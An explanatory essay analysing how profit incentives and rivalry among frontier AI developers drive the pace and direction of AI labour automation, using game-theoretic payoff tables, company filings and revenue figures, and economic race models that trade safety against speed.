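# Economic incentives and competition in the development of general-purpose AI labour

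## The argument that rewards and rivalry drive AI development

A general-purpose AI labour system is an AI system, alone or in a robot, that can do most kinds of paid human work. A chess program or a very good bookkeeping program does not qualify. Several companies are trying to build such systems, including the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which have competitors in China. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time.

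In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that built such systems would own something that employers could use in place of most of their staff. OpenAI also worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote more loosely of periods in which the company would need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems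 before going further.

### Five premises

The worry in the charter rests on an argument about incentives, which has five steps:

1. The prize is very large. (The prize is the profit or market position that goes to whoever first succeeds, or does best, in automating work.)
2. Being early wins more of it.
3. Each developer bears only part of the harm that its speed may cause.
4. So each developer goes faster than all of them would choose together.
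5. Agreements to slow down are hard to make and hard to keep.

Most of these steps appear in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI. They assume that companies are motivated only by profit. They do not believe this, but use it as a worst case because most other motives push companies to take more care.

Premise 2 depends on a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from being early. A leading company can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, keep customers who would find it difficult to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. AI may add an advantage that most products lack. OpenAI expects AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If so, the developer with the best system would also have the best help with research,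 and a small lead could grow.

Coming late also has advantages. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait for regulators to decide. Askell and colleagues cite economists who think these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they concede that their own assumption of at least a moderate first-mover advantage may be false for AI. Their argument does not need the race to end in a final invention, however, because a race simply to stay ahead also rewards speed, especially when the gap between companies is small.

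Premise 3 concerns an externality, which is a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. When a car maker sells faulty brakes, for example, some of the victims are pedestrians. In AI, the externality often involves a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The hazard externality is the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others, so the developer does not take it into account.

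This is made worse by the fact that a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion adds a 1% chance of a $20 trillion disaster by hurrying. The expected loss to everyone is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. It therefore gains from hurrying whenever the time saved is worth more to it than that.

Step 4 concerns how developers respond to one another. If one company cuts its spending on safety tests to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives them a reason to cut their own tests. They may all end up in roughly the same places as before, but with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but safety has not collapsed across that industry. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers already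 make drug companies pay for much of the harm they do. Whether Premise 3 holds therefore depends partly on the law, which legislators can change.

### Two games

Whether step 4 follows from the first three premises depends on what each developer gains or loses under each combination of choices. The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, A and B, who each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means developing or releasing a system more slowly than the developer could, or not at all. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

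| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the name comes from a story about prison sentences that Albert Tucker made up to explain the game to psychologists.

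The game changes if a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed system endangers its owner as well, or because a regulator fines it. If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (3 against 2). If B races, A still prefers to race. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

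A little algebra shows how much trust is enough. Let p be the probability that A gives to B's holding back. In the original table A expects 3p from holding back and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from racing. Racing is ahead by 1 whatever p is, so no amount of trust helps. In the altered game racing brings 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, and holding back is better as soon as p exceeds one half. Askell and colleagues derive from the same comparison five things that favour cooperation:

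- more trust that the other side will cooperate;
- a larger gain from mutual restraint;
- a smaller loss from holding back alone;
- a smaller gain from racing alone;
- a worse result when everyone races.

So the dispute over whether restraint can last is largely about which game the developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs the case for racing between states as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, arguing that racing is not in a state's own interest. Katzke and Futerman take a similar view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) of a race between the United States and China to build AI far beyond human ability. They think such a race threatens each state with war, loss of control over the system and upheaval at home, so each would rather not build it if the other did not. They set the value of mutual restraint at 10. Replacing the 3 in the altered game with this figure lowers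 the trust required from one half to one ninth, so they hold that even far from perfect inspection of a rival could suffice.

They also give a contrasting example. A government estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one. If it abstains, it estimates a 20% chance that its rival will build one, with equally bad results. It therefore goes ahead. On these figures, waiting would be better only if the government could reduce the second risk below 10%, for instance through a treaty it trusted.

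An argument about states may not carry over to companies. A government that fears for its country's survival counts most of the disaster as its own loss, whereas a company can lose only what it is worth. But a disaster that ended the whole industry would leave even the winner without profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the idea that each company may fear that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, but that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe may also restrain one another.

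Companies that compete repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence, which makes cooperation easier than the one-off table suggests. Very fast progress would remove some of this advantage, since a company that has fallen far behind may never get the chance to retaliate. Restraint is also harder to identify in practice than in the table, where companies choose between two labelled options. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has kept its promise to be careful, and a promise that nobody can check does little to change p. This is the main support for premise 5. One way round the difficulty is a limit on the speed of development that binds every developer at once and that an authority can enforce.

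### Amodei's "glittering prize"

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, made a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilization finds it very difficult to place any restraint on it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identified this as the bleakest passage in the essay.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is rivalry. If one company does not build powerful AI, he writes, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody has a meaningful way to make them stop. The second is politics. With trillions of dollars a year at stake (he values all labour in the economy at $60 trillion a year), American policymakers have rejected even simple measures such as controls on chip exports. This adds to premise 5, because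 players in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a rule that bound them all, whereas Amodei argues that the prize also creates interests opposed to such a rule.

Amodei's first reason is hard to reconcile with premise 2. If rivals are only slightly behind, a company achieves little by pausing alone, but hurrying also gains it only a short lead, which helps little unless short leads are very valuable. He still thinks something can be done, and proposes denying chips to autocracies for a few years, using the time gained to work more carefully, and putting the race among companies in democracies under a common legal framework.

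Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which is in the race he describes. Quartz remarked that he spoke "from a podium built out of venture capital". The belief that someone else would build the technology anyway is convenient for someone building it, though in the same essay he asks for regulation of his own industry and for higher taxes that might fall on it. The passage is good evidence of how one developer explains its situation, but much weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Fudenberg and Koh note that by September 2026 he was calling for pacing, which means slowing capability research so that safety work can keep up, without ending development.

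### Three conclusions that need different premises

People use the argument to support three claims: that incentives speed up development, that they steer it towards replacing workers, and that they make restraint unlikely. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The claim about pace depends on premise 1 and on an unlisted assumption that spending more speeds up progress. If more chips and researchers bring the result sooner, a large enough reward gives even a company without rivals a reason to hurry. Premise 2 strengthens that reason. Premise 3 bears only on whether development is faster than it should be.

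The claim about direction requires showing that automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a worker, pays developers better than augmentation, in which it helps the worker do the task. None of the five premises includes this comparison. Both can earn a great deal of money, so the potential for large profits doesn't by itself determine which one developers will pursue. Keep the Future Human, an essay that opposes the race to AGI, says AI companies believe that an individual will not pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but that a company will pay that much to replace the individual's labour. This is an advocate's account of what companies are thinking, and it needs checking against what customers buy. Amodei expects the market to produce both cost-cutting with fewer staff and greater output with the same staff, and thinks developers have some room to steer customers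 towards the second.

The claim about restraint depends on premises 2, 3 and 5 and on payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma. The size of the prize matters less, since multiplying every number in the table by a thousand would change neither game, and the second would still require the same trust. A bigger prize makes restraint harder only if it widens the gap between racing and holding back, for example because the winner keeps most of it. If the prize would still be available after a joint delay and would be divided in the same way, its size is no reason to refuse the delay. Even a sound argument that restraint is "unlikely" would fall well short of showing that full automation is inevitable, because that claim covers every developer in every country for as long as the technology remains possible.

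### What evidence could bear on the premises

Company filings and accounts bear on premise 1 because they record what developers spend and earn, and what investors pay for a stake in them. They are poor evidence of motive, since a company that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips may be seeking large rewards, trying to stay ahead of a rival, or both.

Economic modellers examine the steps between the premises by fixing the payoffs and working out what self-interested players would do. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the race between states in this way, as a choice between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. Such work can show whether premises 2 and 3 are enough to produce step 4, but not whether real developers face those payoffs. Laboratory experiments use people as the players, so they can show whether people race when a model predicts they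 will. However, the stakes are small, and the participants do not run AI companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the usefulness of models and experiments depends on the conditions built into them, and that competition need not always reduce safety.

Studies of races in science and other industries are a better test of whether rivals cut corners, because the participants have real careers and money at stake. However, the regulators, customers and possible harms all differ from those in AI. Historical cases are more useful for premise 5, because they can show which valuable technologies people agreed to hold back and how long the agreements lasted. These cases are a biased sample, though, because a technology that nobody pursued leaves few records.

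The conduct of AI developers is the most relevant evidence. Their record can show whether they keep promises like the one in OpenAI's charter under commercial pressure, and the attempts to slow down in 2026 test premise 5 directly. But the companies are few, the period is short and the latest attempts are unfinished. Surveys of staff, experts and the public can add what conduct does not reveal about people's beliefs about the payoffs and how far they trust the other side to hold back. Survey answers are still an imperfect guide to what people do when a rival is about to release a product.

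## How large the reward for automating work is

The size of the world economy sets an upper limit on the prize in premise 1. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Workers receive part of it as pay, and the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies receive the rest. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that American workers receive about 60% of their country's income. The International Labour Organization estimates the worldwide share at about 52%, which puts the world's pay at about $61 trillion a year. That is close to the $60 trillion at which Amodei valued all labour.

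Dividing that sum between cognitive and physical work is harder, because most jobs contain both. A nurse, for example, reads charts and lifts patients. Anthropic estimates that knowledge workers did work worth more than $40 trillion in 2025. If all of that were pay, they would receive about two thirds of the world's pay, and physical work would account for the other $21 trillion. But that figure may include what equipment contributes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* values all the tasks done in the United States by people and by their machines and software at over $30 trillion, roughly the country's entire output. If the $40 trillion is output in the same sense, and labour gets its usual 52% of it, knowledge workers earn only about $21 trillion.

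The world's payroll for cognitive work is probably between $21 trillion and $40 trillion. An AI system could compete for most of that without a robot, and for the rest of the $61 trillion with a capable one.

### The market figures in two share prospectuses

The $40 trillion figure for the value of knowledge work comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. An American company must file this document before it sells shares to the public. The claim is a single sentence, which Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes in full from the amended version. Anthropic says it "believes" knowledge work had this value, and describes its near-term opportunity as increasing that value by making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive".

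Companies that are about to sell shares usually give a total addressable market, meaning the revenue they could earn if every possible customer bought from them. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, by Wall Street Journal reporters, treats the $40 trillion as one, though Anthropic did not label it that way, and compares it with earlier filings. The software company Snowflake multiplied its number of potential customers by what each might spend. In 2020, Airbnb counted all spending on stays and experiences and got $3.4 trillion. Anthropic went further by counting the work itself, which the reporters think makes its figure harder to check.

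Anthropic cites a much smaller outside estimate of AI's overall effect. The research firm IDC expects investment in AI to have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, or less than $4 trillion a year if spread over six years. Anthropic says the impact could be greater.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI, put its addressable market at $28.5 trillion when it prepared its own listing in the spring. As Fortune (2026) set out, very little of this has to do with rockets:

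| Part of SpaceX's market figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Space | $0.37 trillion |
| Satellite internet and mobile | $1.6 trillion |
| AI: applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion |
| AI: infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI: consumer subscriptions | $0.76 trillion |
| AI: digital advertising | $0.6 trillion |

The figure excludes China and Russia, yet the amount for business applications alone equals nearly a fifth of world output, so it can't be a measure of what businesses now spend on software. SpaceX and Anthropic both assume that AI will replace things companies currently buy in other forms, and employees' pay is by far the largest of these expenses.

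### Why the value of work is not a seller's revenue

Suppose an analyst costs her employer $100,000 a year and an AI system can do half of her work. The system is worth at most $50,000 a year to the employer, and less if reorganising the office costs money or someone has to check the output. A seller with no rivals could charge almost $50,000. If a second seller offers an equally good system, and each system costs $5,000 a year to run, the sellers will undercut each other until the price is close to $5,000. The system still does work that used to cost $50,000, but the seller receives about $5,000 in revenue and makes almost no profit. The employer keeps the difference, or passes it on to its own customers if it has competitors too.

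The same reasoning applies to the $40 trillion figure, which is based on today's prices for knowledge work. If machines could do most of this work cheaply, the same amount of it would cost less than $40 trillion. People would buy more at the lower price, so total spending could rise or fall.

Sellers also have to show that the systems work in ordinary offices. Cabot Wealth, which publishes advice for investors, reviewed the customer case studies in Anthropic's prospectus and found impressive results in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences, but poor results elsewhere. Because Anthropic chose the case studies, they are more likely to overstate how well its systems work than to understate it.

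### One per cent and ten per cent of $40 trillion

Computing is the main cost to subtract when estimating what a developer would earn from a small share of this market. According to the data firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. This spending therefore took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. The table applies both ratios.

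| | 1% of $40 trillion | 10% of $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue a year | $400 billion | $4 trillion |
| Left after computing, at the second-quarter ratio | $208 billion | $2.1 trillion |
| Left after computing, at the third-quarter ratio | $167 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Revenue as a multiple of Anthropic's latest quarter times four | 6 | 59 |
| Revenue as a multiple of OpenAI's latest quarter times four | 10 | 100 |

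The company would still have to pay staff, salespeople and taxes out of what is left.

The last two rows are based on booked revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI does not publish accounts, but it told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At their third-quarter rate, the two companies together would earn about $108 billion a year, or 0.27% of $40 trillion. This total is rough because the companies have counted revenue differently.

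Run rates are less certain. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often from a single good month. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* cites an unnamed analyst who puts Anthropic's near $90 billion. OpenAI told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, though Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* mentions another report of $70 billion. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), from a German investor site, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion in late November, nearly 20% below the company's target.

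Neither company is making much profit yet. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became a larger liability as the company's value rose. OpenAI's operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

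Computing may take a smaller share in future. Anthropic blamed its weaker third quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which it needed because demand had exceeded supply. Xataka's *El negocio que Anthropic promete a sus inversores vale 40 billones* puts Anthropic's gross margin at 85% for the first half of the year. Gross margin usually includes the cost of serving customers but not the cost of training new models. It therefore shows what a developer could earn if it stopped training them, which no developer facing competition can do for long.

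Growth has been fast enough to make the 1% case plausible. In November 2025 Anthropic planned for revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026 and as much as $70 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. It passed the 2026 figure by the middle of that year, and its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year almost matches the 2028 figure. Reaching the $400 billion of the 1% case would take between two and three more doublings. The 10% case would take nearly six and would give one company revenue equal to 3.4% of today's world output.

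### What a leader can keep

Inventors have historically kept little of what their inventions were worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the total gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers, mainly as lower prices. If AI brought gains of $10 trillion a year and innovators captured the same share, all of them together, including chip designers, would make $220 billion a year in extra profit. But the 2.2% is an average over a whole economy and half a century, and an industry with few sellers and enormous entry costs could capture a larger share.

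AI prices have fallen unusually quickly. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Developers have kept their revenue growing by selling far more and by releasing better models that they can charge more for. Price competition has continued since. Gulf News credits OpenAI's recovery in the autumn partly to "aggressive price cuts", and in October the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models.

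Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so a company with enough chips can sell access to one without having paid to train it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, using a different index, it put the average lag at about three months. If that is still roughly right, a developer can charge a premium for an ability for only a few months before others offer something similar at little more than the cost of computing. However, test scores may understate the gap that customers notice, since Anthropic booked $17 billion in a quarter when its customers could have used free alternatives.

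Rivals can also learn from a leader by buying its product. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That would be around $2 billion on nine months' revenue. Mint thinks these customers are likely to include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

Each model is a risky investment because it may soon be surpassed. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion training a model that then earns $500 million a month after the cost of serving it. The developer breaks even after six months. If a rival releases something better after four months and the customers leave, the developer loses $1 billion. Real customers don't all leave at once, but they seem to respond quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in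 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to three releases that users disliked and a strong model from OpenAI, while noting claims that summer is a slow season anyway.

The companies' ranking by revenue has also changed quickly. In late 2025 OpenAI expected to end the year with a run rate more than four times Anthropic's best forecast of its own revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead. OpenAI lost its lead within a year despite having started earlier and having a better-known product and far more users. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 2, at least for the kind of AI that companies have sold so far.

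### The case for a lasting lead

Others argue that the next stage will be different. RAND has used the phrase "decisive economic advantage" for a lead too large for others to overcome. A developer might gain such a lead through feedback, either from using its own models to help with research or from customer data. A developer with more customers sees more of the tasks its models fail at and can train the next model on them.

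There is some sign in Anthropic's accounts that its customers are finding it harder to leave and that AI is speeding up its research. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with it in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. Large customers build their own software around a supplier's models, which makes it harder for them to switch. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally faster research, and OpenAI would have had trouble regaining ground in that same quarter if Anthropic's research had become anything like 45 times faster. In its prospectus, Anthropic nonetheless treats self-improving AI as necessary to keep up with its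 rivals.

Using AI models to speed up AI research does not by itself make a company's lead permanent. A leader might be six months ahead when its models become good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next six months, it does work that would have taken twelve months at the old pace. The follower has then only reached the point where the leader started, so it is twelve months' worth of work behind instead of six. But the follower's own models can now double its speed, so it can do that work in six months, which means it is still six months behind. If both companies go through the same steps, the gap in ability grows with every acceleration while the gap in time stays the same.

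For the lead to last, the leader has to use those six months to stop the follower from taking the same steps. It might buy up the available chips, sign long contracts with the best customers, or keep its strongest model for its own use so that nobody can learn from its answers. It might also earn so much that no one will finance a rival. None of this has happened yet. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it competes for computing power with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources", and Google, one of its largest suppliers, develops rival models.

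A leader's likely reward depends heavily on which of these accounts is right. If leads remain short, a developer must earn its income again with each new model. If a single winner shut the others out, it could take a large part of the trillions at stake. A company that thinks this even slightly likely has a reason to hurry that its current finances don't reflect.

### What investors are paying for

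A developer's contracts are firmer evidence of what it expects than a market figure, because the developer has to honour them. By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with some running until 2045. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that about $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, before it sold any shares to the public. That easily covers the first year, but Anthropic can't pay for the later years unless its revenue keeps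 growing or investors keep lending.

The total overstates how much Anthropic is bound to spend, because either side can cancel its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. According to Mint, most of the other large contracts that Anthropic disclosed in October cannot be cancelled this way, and Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it uses little of it. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, which is far less than the total but more than it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI has raised its planned spending on computing to about $750 billion through 2030.

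Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and its existing owners had sold $81.3 billion of them at $83 each, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. On 4 December the price closed at $126, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion. (Some reports of the listing gave $2 trillion, probably because they included shares that staff and lenders can still claim.)

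*The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, from the economics newsletter econjared, estimates how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify a valuation of $2 trillion. It assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year, so the company must be worth $3.2 trillion after five years. It also assumes that the shares will then sell at the multiple of profits that is normal for large technology companies. On these assumptions, Anthropic would need $519 billion in yearly revenue by 2031, more than twice what Meta takes in today. A valuation of $1.66 trillion would require about $430 billion, or a little over 1% of $40 trillion. Investors are therefore paying for something like the smaller of the two cases in the table. The share price does not imply that they expect one company to collect even a tenth of the value of knowledge work.

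The share price may not even show that investors expect the 1%. A share price averages over possible futures, so a one-in-five chance of the company being worth $8 trillion would justify $1.6 trillion today, even if it would otherwise be worth nothing. Some buyers also had reasons that had little to do with likely profits. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, said in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) that part of the demand may come from investors "not wanting to miss out". Funds that track a share index must buy whatever is in it, and Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December.

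The suppliers' motives are mixed as well. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the public sale. All of them make chips or sell computing power, and several have large contracts with Anthropic, so part of their money will come back to them as sales. Investing to keep a big customer in business would make sense even if they doubted its long-term profits.

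Anthropic's share price has also moved too much to be a precise estimate. It fell to $73.85 on 25 November, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported a new record eight days later. Between that low and the close on 4 December, the company's market value rose by roughly $700 billion. It seems unlikely that anyone learnt enough about the future of knowledge work in those nine days to justify such a large rise.

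econjared's writers think the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn looks like a bubble, although they call their own analysis highly speculative. If Anthropic reached only half the revenue they calculated, they expect that about $1 trillion of its value would disappear and that the fall would spread to other AI companies. Until that happens, though, mistaken money buys as many chips and hires as many researchers as well-judged money does. A bubble would mean that the prize is smaller than investors believe, but it would still speed up development for as long as it lasted.

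## Economic models in which a prize speeds up development

Investors' money speeds up development, and according to step 4 of the argument, so does competition between companies. Economists worked out much of the logic of this competition in the 1970s and 1980s while studying patents.

### Patent races

A patent goes only to the first inventor, so companies working on the same invention are in a race. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled a race between identical firms. Each firm spends money on research and finishes at a random date, and more spending makes an early date more likely. A firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of the total research effort. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published work on how the structure of an industry affects the speed of research.

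In a simplified model, a patent is worth $100 billion and a firm's chance of winning it equals its share of total spending. A firm with no rivals needs to spend almost nothing. Two competing firms will each spend $25 billion, because another $1 billion would raise a firm's chance from 50% to just under 51%, a gain worth slightly less than $1 billion. Four firms will each spend $18.75 billion, which raises the total from $50 billion to $75 billion. If research speeds up in proportion, the average wait for the invention falls by a third. In general, N firms together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles the spending.

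Most of this extra spending only changes which firm gets the patent. If all four firms halved their budgets, each would still have a one-in-four chance, and together they would save $37.5 billion. This example leaves out the longer wait for the patent that lower spending would cause.

Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, describe conditions under which the number of rival firms does not affect research spending. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, showed that research efforts can rise as the uncertainties facing rival firms become more closely correlated. The uncertainties facing AI developers are probably closely correlated, since the developers use similar methods and hardware, and what works for one tends to work for the others.

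A firm that is far behind may give up because it has more stages left to complete, so each dollar it spends buys a smaller chance of the prize. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In some models without chance, even a tiny lead makes the other firm drop out. Adding chance makes the result less extreme. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader still tries harder than the follower, but both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same result for a race with two stages.

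Rivalry speeds up research most when the contest is close. The AI industry looks like a close contest, given that OpenAI and Anthropic changed places within a year. But a patent race ends when someone wins it, whereas AI developers sell a series of models and can lose one round without leaving the market. Economic models of patent races also leave out any danger to others, so the only harm from hurrying in them is wasted money.

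### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster to this kind of model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

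A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing another team win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case lowering s only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

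The risks teams take also depend on what they know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the top team can take precautions up to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it can take few precautions if its lead is narrow. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 2, which means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

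| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in these cases. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

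AI developers can test one another's products, which puts them close to the right-hand column. Whether this is as harmful as the table suggests depends on how decisive a small lead is. In this model, the slightest lead wins. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) let the weaker side win sometimes. Developers who learn that they are far apart then compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut more corners. Emery and colleagues found that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when small leads are very decisive, and that public knowledge makes everyone better off in less decisive races. How quickly AI developers overtake one another suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far.

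They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race in their model becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, partly because losers tend to be weaker developers who took more risks, and partly because each side relies on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own.

### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If a fixed amount of resources is divided among more firms, the industry puts a larger share of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

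More chips or staff per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. In an industry with few firms, extra resources may also make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Above a critical number of firms, the effect on risk reverses. A limit on computing could therefore make AGI riskier in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each.

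A year earlier, Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached a different conclusion about the number of players. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond an unknown limit it destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the least careful player's choice. Any player that is more careful loses ground without reducing the risk, so all players end up equally careless, at a level set by the one that most wants to win.

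In Polborn's numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth as much to each player as avoiding the catastrophe. If strength matters moderately, two players accept a 7% chance of catastrophe. If it matters so much that a 10% advantage in strength multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 17, they accept 42%. With five players, his formula gives 4% and 32%. The risk is highest with two players because each additional player makes a small extra risk less likely to win the contest. These are the best outcomes the players can hope for. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because nobody gains by keeping restrictions when everyone else has dropped them all.

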